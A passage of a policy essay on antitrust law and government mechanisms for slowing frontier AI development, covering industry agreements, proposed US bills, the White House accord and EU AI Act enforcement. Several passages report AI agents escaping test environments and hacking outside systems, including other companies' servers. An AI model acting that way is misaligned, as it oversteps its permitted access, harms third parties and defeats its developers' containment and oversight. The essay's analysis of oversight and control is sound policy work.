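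| Common test standards | How to measure a danger | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Higher if they design the test to exclude a rival, or all refuse to release a model that fails |
| Common evaluators | Who inspects them and what the inspector checks | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Much higher if one company's failure obliges the others to stop |
| Shared waiting period | How long a new model stays out of research | Unsettled, possibly per se | High | Higher still if it also delays sales |
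| Shared cap on capability | How good a model may be | Probably per se | Very high | Lower only if a law imposes the cap |

A shared waiting period is somewhat easier to defend than a cap. Under Anthropic's version, a company could sell a new model on the day it finished training, and only its own researchers would have to wait. Customers would lose nothing at first, and the companies could say they used the time to make the model safer. But the wait is meant to delay the next model, and the Commission's AdBlue decision shows that an authority can treat a limit on development as seriously as a limit on sales.

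The legally safest forms of cooperation barely affect the pace of progress. Sharing alignment research might even speed companies up by solving problems that would otherwise delay a release.

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait alone, and OpenAI and Google could lawfully copy it after reading the announcement. Section 1 would not apply as long as each company decided for itself, however similar the results looked. But no company could ask another to promise to continue, or make its own restraint conditional on such a promise, and each could drop the wait at any time without telling anyone.

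## Ways to make an agreement between rivals lawful

In September Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between frontier companies "or at least enable" them. Huamani quotes his suggestion that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". No agency has a general power to issue such a waiver, and a waiver for conversations wouldn't cover a shared limit that the companies agreed on as a result.

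The first responses from Washington were hostile. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. The companies continued to seek a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" is the charge that they want protection from competitors.

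On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Signing an accord at the White House doesn't protect companies from antitrust law. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their conduct. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because Congress had laid down a formal procedure for approval and the companies hadn't used it.

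The table compares the formal routes now available or proposed in the United States.

| Route | Who must act | Time needed | Whom it binds | Does it stop private suits? | Could it cover a capability limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Days in an emergency, usually months | Nobody | No | In theory, but approval is unlikely |
| Cooperative research statute | The companies, by filing a notice | Up to 90 days after signing | Nobody beyond the venture's own contract | No, but it can reduce damages | No, unless Congress amends it |
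| Defense Production Act, section 708 | The president and the attorney general | About three months in 2020 | Companies that choose to join | It gives them a defence | Possibly; nobody has tried |
| New exemption | Congress | Months or years | Companies that choose to agree | Yes, within its terms | Only if Congress says so |
| Joint petition | The companies | None | Nobody | Yes, for the petition itself | They can ask for a limit but not adopt one |
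| Legal duty | Congress or a state | Months or years | Every company the law covers | Yes, for obeying it | Yes |

### A letter from the Justice Department

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department replies in a business review letter that it has no present intention of suing, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Frontier companies had not asked by late 2025. Felstead suggests they may have feared that the department would decline to say, which would leave them no safer and draw attention to the plan.

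The department can act fast. In 2020 it promised answers within seven days on pandemic projects that affected public health, and it quickly cleared a group of medical distributors to work together on supplying masks and gowns. But those companies wanted to get more goods to hospitals, and a request to hold back a product would be much harder to approve.

Even a favourable letter is weak protection, because the department can change its mind and the letter doesn't bind states or customers. But in practice the department has treated full disclosure as a reason not to prosecute, which would matter to executives worried about prison. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so a letter couldn't cover any agreement the companies have already made, and subscribers suing them allege that they have made one.

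The letter would come from an Antitrust Division under unusually direct political control. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward quietly began supervising the division in the summer. In September he said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. A company that relied on a letter would therefore depend on the administration's continued goodwill. One antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought review letters were well suited to the problem but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

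General guidance would reach more companies than a letter to one group. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead wants new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research, and reported in June that the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into the subject.

The old guidelines would be a poor model for pacing. They presumed joint research lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. Two of the five best-known American frontier companies could have worked together under that presumption, but adding a third would have lost it. A pacing agreement needs nearly every company to join, which is when competition authorities worry most.

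### The cooperative research statute

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because companies said fear of antitrust suits was holding back joint research, and in 1993 it extended the law to joint production. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, not three times as much. The members don't need the agencies' approval. In the earlier example of overcharged subscribers, notification would reduce the damages from $600 million to $200 million.

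Felstead thinks the statute already covers much of what safety researchers want to do together, such as designing tests in which they attack each other's models, or exchanging benchmarks. It doesn't cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products. It also generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict a member's other research and development. This exclusion is even more damaging to pacing, because a waiting period or a cap on capabilities research would impose such a restriction.

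Felstead proposes an amendment to let companies agree to pause in response to specific dangers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The amendment would stop courts from automatically condemning a pause, but the companies would still have to win under the rule of reason. Because of the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers, a court applying that rule may refuse to count safety as a benefit, so Congress would also have to instruct courts to consider it.

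### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry towards national defence. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708, on voluntary agreements, is permanent. Section 708 is the existing American law closest to what Amodei requested, though Felstead mentions it only as a subject for future work.

The president, or an official with delegated authority, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The government then invites companies to negotiate. A federal official chairs the meetings, somebody keeps a full transcript, and antitrust officials can attend. Before an agreement takes effect, its government sponsor must certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. The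 agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed.

Companies that follow these rules have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including claims by customers. The defence covers the negotiations as well as the finished agreement, so the president would not need a new law to protect the conversations Amodei wants. The defence fails if the government doesn't actively supervise the agreement, or if a plaintiff shows that a company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

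The Maritime Administration has used section 708 for decades to arrange commercial shipping for the military. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to coordinate medical supplies, reaching an agreement in August, just under three months after the first public meeting in May. In 2025 the Energy Department began organising nuclear fuel companies under it. All three uses were meant to make industry deliver more.

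The section does not expressly forbid an agreement to do less. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a threat of AI agents taking over the internet might qualify. But the president would have to declare that American companies' own progress endangered the country, and a court might well question such an unusual use of the Act. A company could also refuse to join, or leave later.

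### A new exemption

Congress could write a new exemption for AI safety. In a March Lawfare article, Felstead suggested modeling it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets competitors exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an AI version that would protect the exchange of "information or assistance" to investigate or reduce a frontier model's risks. The agencies could still go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead sees considerable merit in the draft, which would let Anthropic warn OpenAI about a dangerous flaw, but a promise to train weaker models is hard to describe as information or assistance.

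Congress had taken up the idea before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The companies' lobbying in the autumn shows that they still lacked the protection they wanted.

An exemption broad enough for a capability limit would let companies sue a rival that broke a pacing agreement. At present, the rival could argue that the agreement was void, because courts don't enforce illegal contracts. But an exemption only permits an agreement, so the companies could still choose a limit too loose to slow any of them, and customers would have lost the right to challenge it.

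Congress could reduce that risk by requiring an agency to approve each agreement and by setting an expiry date. The Chamber's experts were mostly unwilling to go even that far. One feared that technical change would soon make the statute obsolete, and preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily. That flexibility is useful to the public, but a company couldn't safely stake billions of dollars on guidance that an agency might withdraw.

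### Hanley and Rao's case against an exemption

Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they don't object to companies discussing safety. They intend their structure for the talks to serve "until real leadership arrives in Washington", so in their view the companies don't need an exemption to begin.

The companies' own behaviour partly supports them, since OpenAI began working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind without waiting for an exemption. The request also seems to have grown, from a "narrow waiver" for conversations in September to a "broad exemption" for a slowdown in Law360's October account. This may mean only that different companies wanted different things, or that their lawyers had worked out what a shared limit would require. But anyone who suspected that safety talks were a way to get wider permission would have seen the change as evidence.

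Antitrust law gives a fair idea of how rivals could hold legally safe talks. The participants would publish an agenda, keep minutes, and have a lawyer present who could stop the discussion. They would discuss test methods and past incidents but not commercial plans. An independent organisation would collect anything sensitive and give each company only what it needed to fix a danger. Each company would decide by itself what to do. These talks could spread good safety practices quickly, but they couldn't produce a promise to slow down.

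The best reply to Hanley and Rao is that an honest company would also want protection from lawsuits like the one filed in September, even if it expected to win. Amodei's November proposals also fit badly with the idea that he merely wants freedom from antitrust law. He asked for the government to be able to block training runs and said that complying with regulation shouldn't shield AI companies from liability, according to Parekh. A market leader might still like rules that are expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

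Hanley and Rao are persuasive about talks, but the companies would need legal protection for a joint capability limit even if every one of them were sincere.

### Permission in Europe and Britain

American permission wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. EU law exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and a court or authority may later disagree. A separate EU regulation gives joint research more certainty, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25 per cent or less, and agreements to limit output usually don't qualify. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this doesn't bind courts.

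Britain has a quicker route. A minister can exclude a category of agreements from the main ban on anticompetitive agreements if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. A similar order could cover a capability limit. It would stop claims under that ban in British courts but would not protect a company sued in California.

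### Asking the government together

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, rivals may jointly ask the government for a rule that they couldn't lawfully agree on themselves. In the first case, decided in 1961, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to damage their competitors. The employees' open letter in July is the sort of request the doctrine protects.

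The protection covers the request but not everything companies might do to get it granted. In the 1980s, lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get the government to act. If frontier companies jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law, they would be in a similar position.

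Lobbying a private body is also riskier than lobbying a government. Makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote down plastic conduit. Many states and cities routinely adopted the association's code as law, but in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies couldn't claim antitrust immunity, because the association was private. Hassabis's proposed standards body could face the same problem if its industry funders controlled its decisions.

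### A duty on each company

Frontier companies can therefore lawfully work together on a bill that would require each of them to slow down. If the bill passed, they wouldn't need an agreement, because each would owe its duty to the government. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

A statutory duty would also bind a company that wanted to keep racing, whereas Meta, for example, could decline to join a voluntary agreement. If inspection was good and the penalties were large enough, each company would have much less reason to fear that slowing down would let a rival get ahead.

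Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments needed a more substantial role. In the second essay, Amodei turned from a waiver to legislation. Parekh reports that he considered a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research, but now prefers to have a qualified agency block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. If companies adopted OpenAI's shared limits by agreement, they would face a direct antitrust risk. Amodei's approach would avoid most of that risk, provided the agency made the decisions.

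That condition matters most for a state law. California once required wine producers to set resale prices and then enforced the prices they chose. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1980 because the state neither set the prices nor reviewed whether they were reasonable. In 2015 the Court also denied antitrust immunity to a North Carolina dental board, run mainly by practising dentists, that had told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. A state therefore couldn't safely order companies to obey a capability limit and let the industry choose the limit. Congress could expressly allow this, but the companies would then be setting their own limit.

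In 1969 cigarette manufacturers offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971, so the companies no longer needed to trust each other or negotiate the terms with their rivals.

An advertising ban is easy to write and check, because anyone with a television can see a breach. For AI, the government would have to choose a measure of capability, set a threshold, get access to unreleased models and hire people who could tell when a company was gaming the test. It would also have to defend its choices in court if a company challenged them. The companies hold most of the information the government would need. The doctrine that protects their joint request for a law would also protect a joint campaign to weaken it.

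## A government that authorises the slowdown and also wants to win

If Congress made slowing down a legal duty, federal officials would decide when the duty applied, how strictly to enforce it and when to end it. They would work for a government that has promised to win the AI race.

### What Washington gains from speed

*Winning the Race* (2025), the Trump administration's AI action plan, aims for "global AI dominance". Its introduction, signed by David Sacks and two other officials, calls the race "America's to win". A limit on American companies would shorten their lead over Chinese ones, so officials would be tempted to delay it until the lead looked comfortable. They would also face pressure to lift it whenever a Chinese company released a strong model, although the release would not make American models any safer.

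The armed forces and intelligence agencies want the same models that a limit would hold back. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous if criminals can use it, but useful to an agency that spies on foreign networks. An official could therefore stop a company from selling such a model while asking it to keep improving the model for the government.

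The Pentagon has also punished a company for setting its own limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split. A company that had been through this would hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its next model would be late, even though the dispute was not about the pace of AI development.

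Officials are also responsible for an economy that relies on AI spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4 per cent of the US economy, accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the benefit, because the country imports much of the hardware. Basu reported in September that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A president who halted training would be blamed if share prices fell, and would get little credit if the halt prevented a disaster.

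The government is an investor too. It took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and that December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Neither company trains frontier models, but both arrangements are worth more to the government when chip sales rise.

| Interest | Triggering a limit | Enforcing it | Lifting it |
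|---|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of China | Wait until the lead looks safe | Go easy on the leading company | Lift it when a Chinese model catches up |
| Military and intelligence use | Stop public sales but let work for agencies continue | Exempt classified projects | Release useful suppliers first |
| Growth and share prices | Avoid acting before an election or in a weak market | Prefer warnings to fines | Lift it after a market fall |
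| Chip revenue and shareholdings | Choose limits that leave chip sales alone | Resist monitoring that makes chips harder to sell | Lift it when chip orders fall |

Officials also have reasons to slow AI. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that voters had used the November midterms to say they were "unhappy about AI". No administration wants a catastrophe during its term, either. But these reasons are strongest after something has gone wrong, and a slowdown has to start before then.

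### Stopping Fable 5 with export controls

The government has already shown that it can take a model off the market. In June it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn 2026), and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply. OpenAI then had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6.

Export controls suit this kind of intervention because they let the government act quickly and with little explanation. The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to shut a model off for everyone. The department can tell a single company by letter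 that it needs a licence, without writing a general rule. The 2018 statute that governs these controls exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

The same features make export controls a poor way to run a slowdown. They govern who may receive a model but put little limit on how quickly a company may build the next one. An order about foreign access gave Anthropic's American staff no reason to stop using Fable 5 for research while it was off sale. Such an order suits the government's interest in winning, because it keeps the technology from other countries and lets development continue at home.

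Companies also have no published test to prepare for, so they can't know in advance what would get a model suspended, and outsiders, including foreign governments, can't distinguish a safety decision from a favour or a punishment. Kahn reported that, partly because of the June restriction, Britain had begun assessing how much losing access to the best American models would harm its economy and security. If Washington later asked other countries to support a limit on AI, some would wonder whether it was protecting them or its own lead.

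More regular rules may be coming. The administration's reported approach was to test frontier models before release and open-weight models once they came close to the frontier. Amodei supported this approach in an August post on X but reserved judgement on the details.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six people signed the accord with Trump on 29 September. Mascellino lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

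The accord calls on companies that train or deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
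3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the company would hire the fourth. A good version could still catch many problems. The first layer should detect an agent that breaks out of a test, and a board committee makes it harder for an executive to suppress the report. Basu mentions a *New York Times* investigation, published that same day, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent committee might have heard those warnings.

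None of the layers limits how fast a company may advance. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a company that ignores it faces no fine under it. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and could in principle treat a broken promise of this kind as deception. But it would have to show exactly what the company had promised, which is hard when the text mostly describes what companies should do.

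The signatures also show how little the accord settles. Zuckerberg had argued publicly against the July letter, yet he signed the accord alongside Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down. Amodei called the accord only "a start", but he also said at the meeting that "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they would have had months to shape any law Congress later passed.

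### Who could stop a model under the proposed laws

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private verification organisations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would each have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

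The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only by making new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

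Politico published Anthropic's own draft on 16 October, and the company confirmed it was genuine. The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block anything. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.

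Evaluators under the draft would register with Commerce but need no licence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, as many auditors in Gujarat did when plants chose and paid them. The FRONTIER Act also lets the company choose, but it discourages leniency because a verifier could lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the company had failed to fix it.

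Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic defended the draft as the framework it had promoted since June. But in June its chief executive wanted the power to block models to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and the blocking power in the leaked draft covers only the first three. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

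Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's November essay asked for considerably more. Its five principles, as Stanton sets them out, are:

- a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or deploys one internally, with mandatory disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with government power to block releases, training and internal use;
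- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a speed limit on using new models to build their successors;
- a law that moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit on pace | Who tests | Who can stop a model, and on what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | The company and an outside evaluator | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody | A licensed verifier, retained by the company | The Secretary of Commerce, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
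| Anthropic's October draft | Nobody | A registered evaluator, which the company may pay | A federal judge, if Commerce proves a foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Amodei's November principles | Congress, or an agency it chooses | A government agency or a licensed organisation | The government, on a finding of unacceptable risk |

### Emergency powers and a slowdown

Only the November principles contain a limit on pace, and they are an outline. The two drafted bills are for emergencies. Commerce would struggle to use either bill to stop a model that doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, because such a model would not by itself kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Yet Amodei wants the industry to slow down in that situation.

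A bold Secretary might read the FRONTIER Act broadly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which could cover a present risk of a later disaster. If evaluators thought a model had a 5 per cent chance of helping someone cause an epidemic within two years, the government could argue that the risk existed today. The company would reply that "imminent" must limit which risks count, and a court would have to decide which reading was right.

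A bigger problem is that the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary can raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. As training methods improve, some of the strongest models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in. The threshold of 10²⁵ that Anthropic proposed in June would cover more of them.

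The fines are small for companies of this size. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. In August Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than 6 per cent of daily revenue. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which would probably worry executives more. Anthropic's June framework proposed penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

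Both bills leave it to the Commerce Department, whose main job is promoting American industry, to decide whether to start a slowdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would forbid any other agency or official to suspend a model, and Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds. If the Secretary preferred to let a dangerous model run because a Chinese rival was close behind, a verifier could report the danger but do nothing more.

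Judges do protect against the opposite abuse, in which the government blocks a model to punish its maker. Anthropic has good reason to want that protection, and federal courts can issue temporary orders within days when the case is clear. But a court can't order a stop unless Commerce requests it. Letting the licensed verifier impose a short stop, which the Secretary could lift only by publishing reasons, would protect better against a government that didn't want to act.

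The government's interests could also affect verifiers' decisions through the standard they apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, they assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the benefits include staying ahead of China, a very risky model could pass. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a verifier would not have to count what an intelligence agency might do with the model.

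Even willing officials would need staff and time. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up that office. Under the bill, the Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The office would have 180 days to write its main rules, and Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in less time than that.

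In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as waiting in a House committee. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, it must be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. Senate Democrats say AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that Trump would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Parthasarathy is more hopeful, since Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

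### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to favour the firms it is meant to constrain. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, treats regulation as something an industry buys from politicians with votes and money. In return, the state can keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes, hold up prices or pay subsidies. If a rule brings five companies $1 billion each and costs 100 million customers $50 each, the companies tend to get it, because each company has a strong reason to lobby and each customer has almost none.

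Stigler's examples included the federal airline regulator, which had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight, while farmers wanted heavier trucks. Limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, so that trucks threatened them less. The limits reflected the strength of each interest group, although everyone defended them as protection for the roads.

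Sacks applies this argument to Anthropic. According to Kahn, Sacks accuses the company of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, and mockingly calls the agency he expects to result "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Testing would indeed be a heavier burden for smaller companies. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.03 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $65 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite health inspections, and that most people are glad somebody tests drivers.

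Amodei replies that who benefits depends on the details. In his August post he pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them. He prefers pacing that would slow "the very best models" and leave companies that are catching up unconstrained, which he says would hurt the leaders' business.

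He is right about that version. If a leader is 10 points ahead on a capability index and may gain only 10 points a year, while its rival is free to gain 20, the lead is gone after a year. A waiting period for every frontier company would keep them in the same order. Amodei's November principles include both a waiting period and a general limit on the rate of progress, but they don't specify whether the limit would exempt the companies that are behind, so his answer to Sacks is a statement of intent until that detail is written.

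The October draft doesn't fit Sacks's theory well. An incumbent trying to shut out competitors should ask for expensive tests and licences, but safety advocates attacked Anthropic for asking for too little. The draft better fits another kind of capture, in which an industry accepts regulation but makes sure that it is weak. A more sympathetic explanation is Mowshowitz's view, quoted by Hashim, that Anthropic fears the government's power over it more than the government's weakness towards everyone else. That fear is reasonable after the dispute with the Pentagon. Either motive would give the public the same weak law, and one leaked draft isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

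### Karpf's case against leaving it to company heads

Karpf doesn't think the motive matters much. He complains that the plan suits Anthropic, and also objects that the company can revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient. He would rather see existing law enforced, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who argues that the agency could already hold AI companies liable for much of the harm their products do.

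He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because of pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that, and works at the next desk, will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry raises evaluators' pay to match, it will be paying the people who evaluate it. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts before it collapsed in 2001.

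The point about pay is persuasive, and barring assessors from joining companies they recently assessed would only partly address it. The comparison with Enron is weaker support than Karpf suggests for his argument that monitoring fails without the force of government. American securities law already required Enron to have an independent auditor, yet Andersen still failed. The legal requirement wasn't enough when Enron chose its auditor and, in 2000, paid it more for other services than for the audit.

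Karpf's alternative also depends on who controls the state. An FTC under this administration could bring the cases that Khan describes, but its leaders would answer to a president who praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei himself wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's argument is a strong reason to keep company heads from writing the rules, but a weaker reason to expect the current government to write or enforce better ones.

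### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Union has less to lose from a slowdown, since it has no company level with Anthropic or OpenAI. It also has a binding law, the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The strictest duties, which include assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents, are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

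The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Using the previous year's turnover greatly lowers the maximum fine for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its annual revenue rate was $65 billion in August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, so its turnover for 2025 was probably below $9.3 billion. The largest fine the Commission could impose in 2026 would then be less than $280 million, or under two days of revenue at the August rate. A fine in 2027 could be several times larger.

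The law may soon get its first serious test. By October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't reach such incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can say that they were running a closed laboratory test that went wrong. The Commission can answer that a test in which an agent breaks into another company's servers is taking place in real-world conditions, whatever the developer intended. The Hugging Face incident involved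 two models, and the argument for the exclusion is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, than for its unreleased research system.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models matters more for a slowdown than the size of any fine. The Act's preamble suggests that its duties don't cover a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product the company sells. A company could argue that this exempts a model that only helps to design its successor. The European Commission took a broader view in its 2025 guidance, under which a model's life begins with its main training run and the duties on serious risks apply from then on. If the courts accept that view, European officials could ask about a dangerous model before its release, at least when the company means to sell it in Europe.

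They still couldn't stop a company from training a model in the United States if it kept the model out of Europe. A company ordered to withdraw a product could leave the European market and continue its work at home. Britain has already begun to assess what it would lose without the best models, and the Commission would have to do the same before issuing an order that might drive a company out.

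## Developers outside the agreement, above all in China

American and European laws can't require a company in Beijing to slow down. A slowdown that binds only Western companies lets everyone else catch up, so the time it gains depends on how far ahead those companies are when it begins.

### What a lead can buy

Suppose the leaders are L months ahead, so that the followers will reach today's frontier in L months, and both groups have been advancing at the same pace. The leaders now slow to a fraction s of that pace while the followers carry on as before. Count progress in months of work at the old pace. After t months the leaders stand at L + st and the followers at t, so the followers draw level after

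t = L / (1 − s) months.

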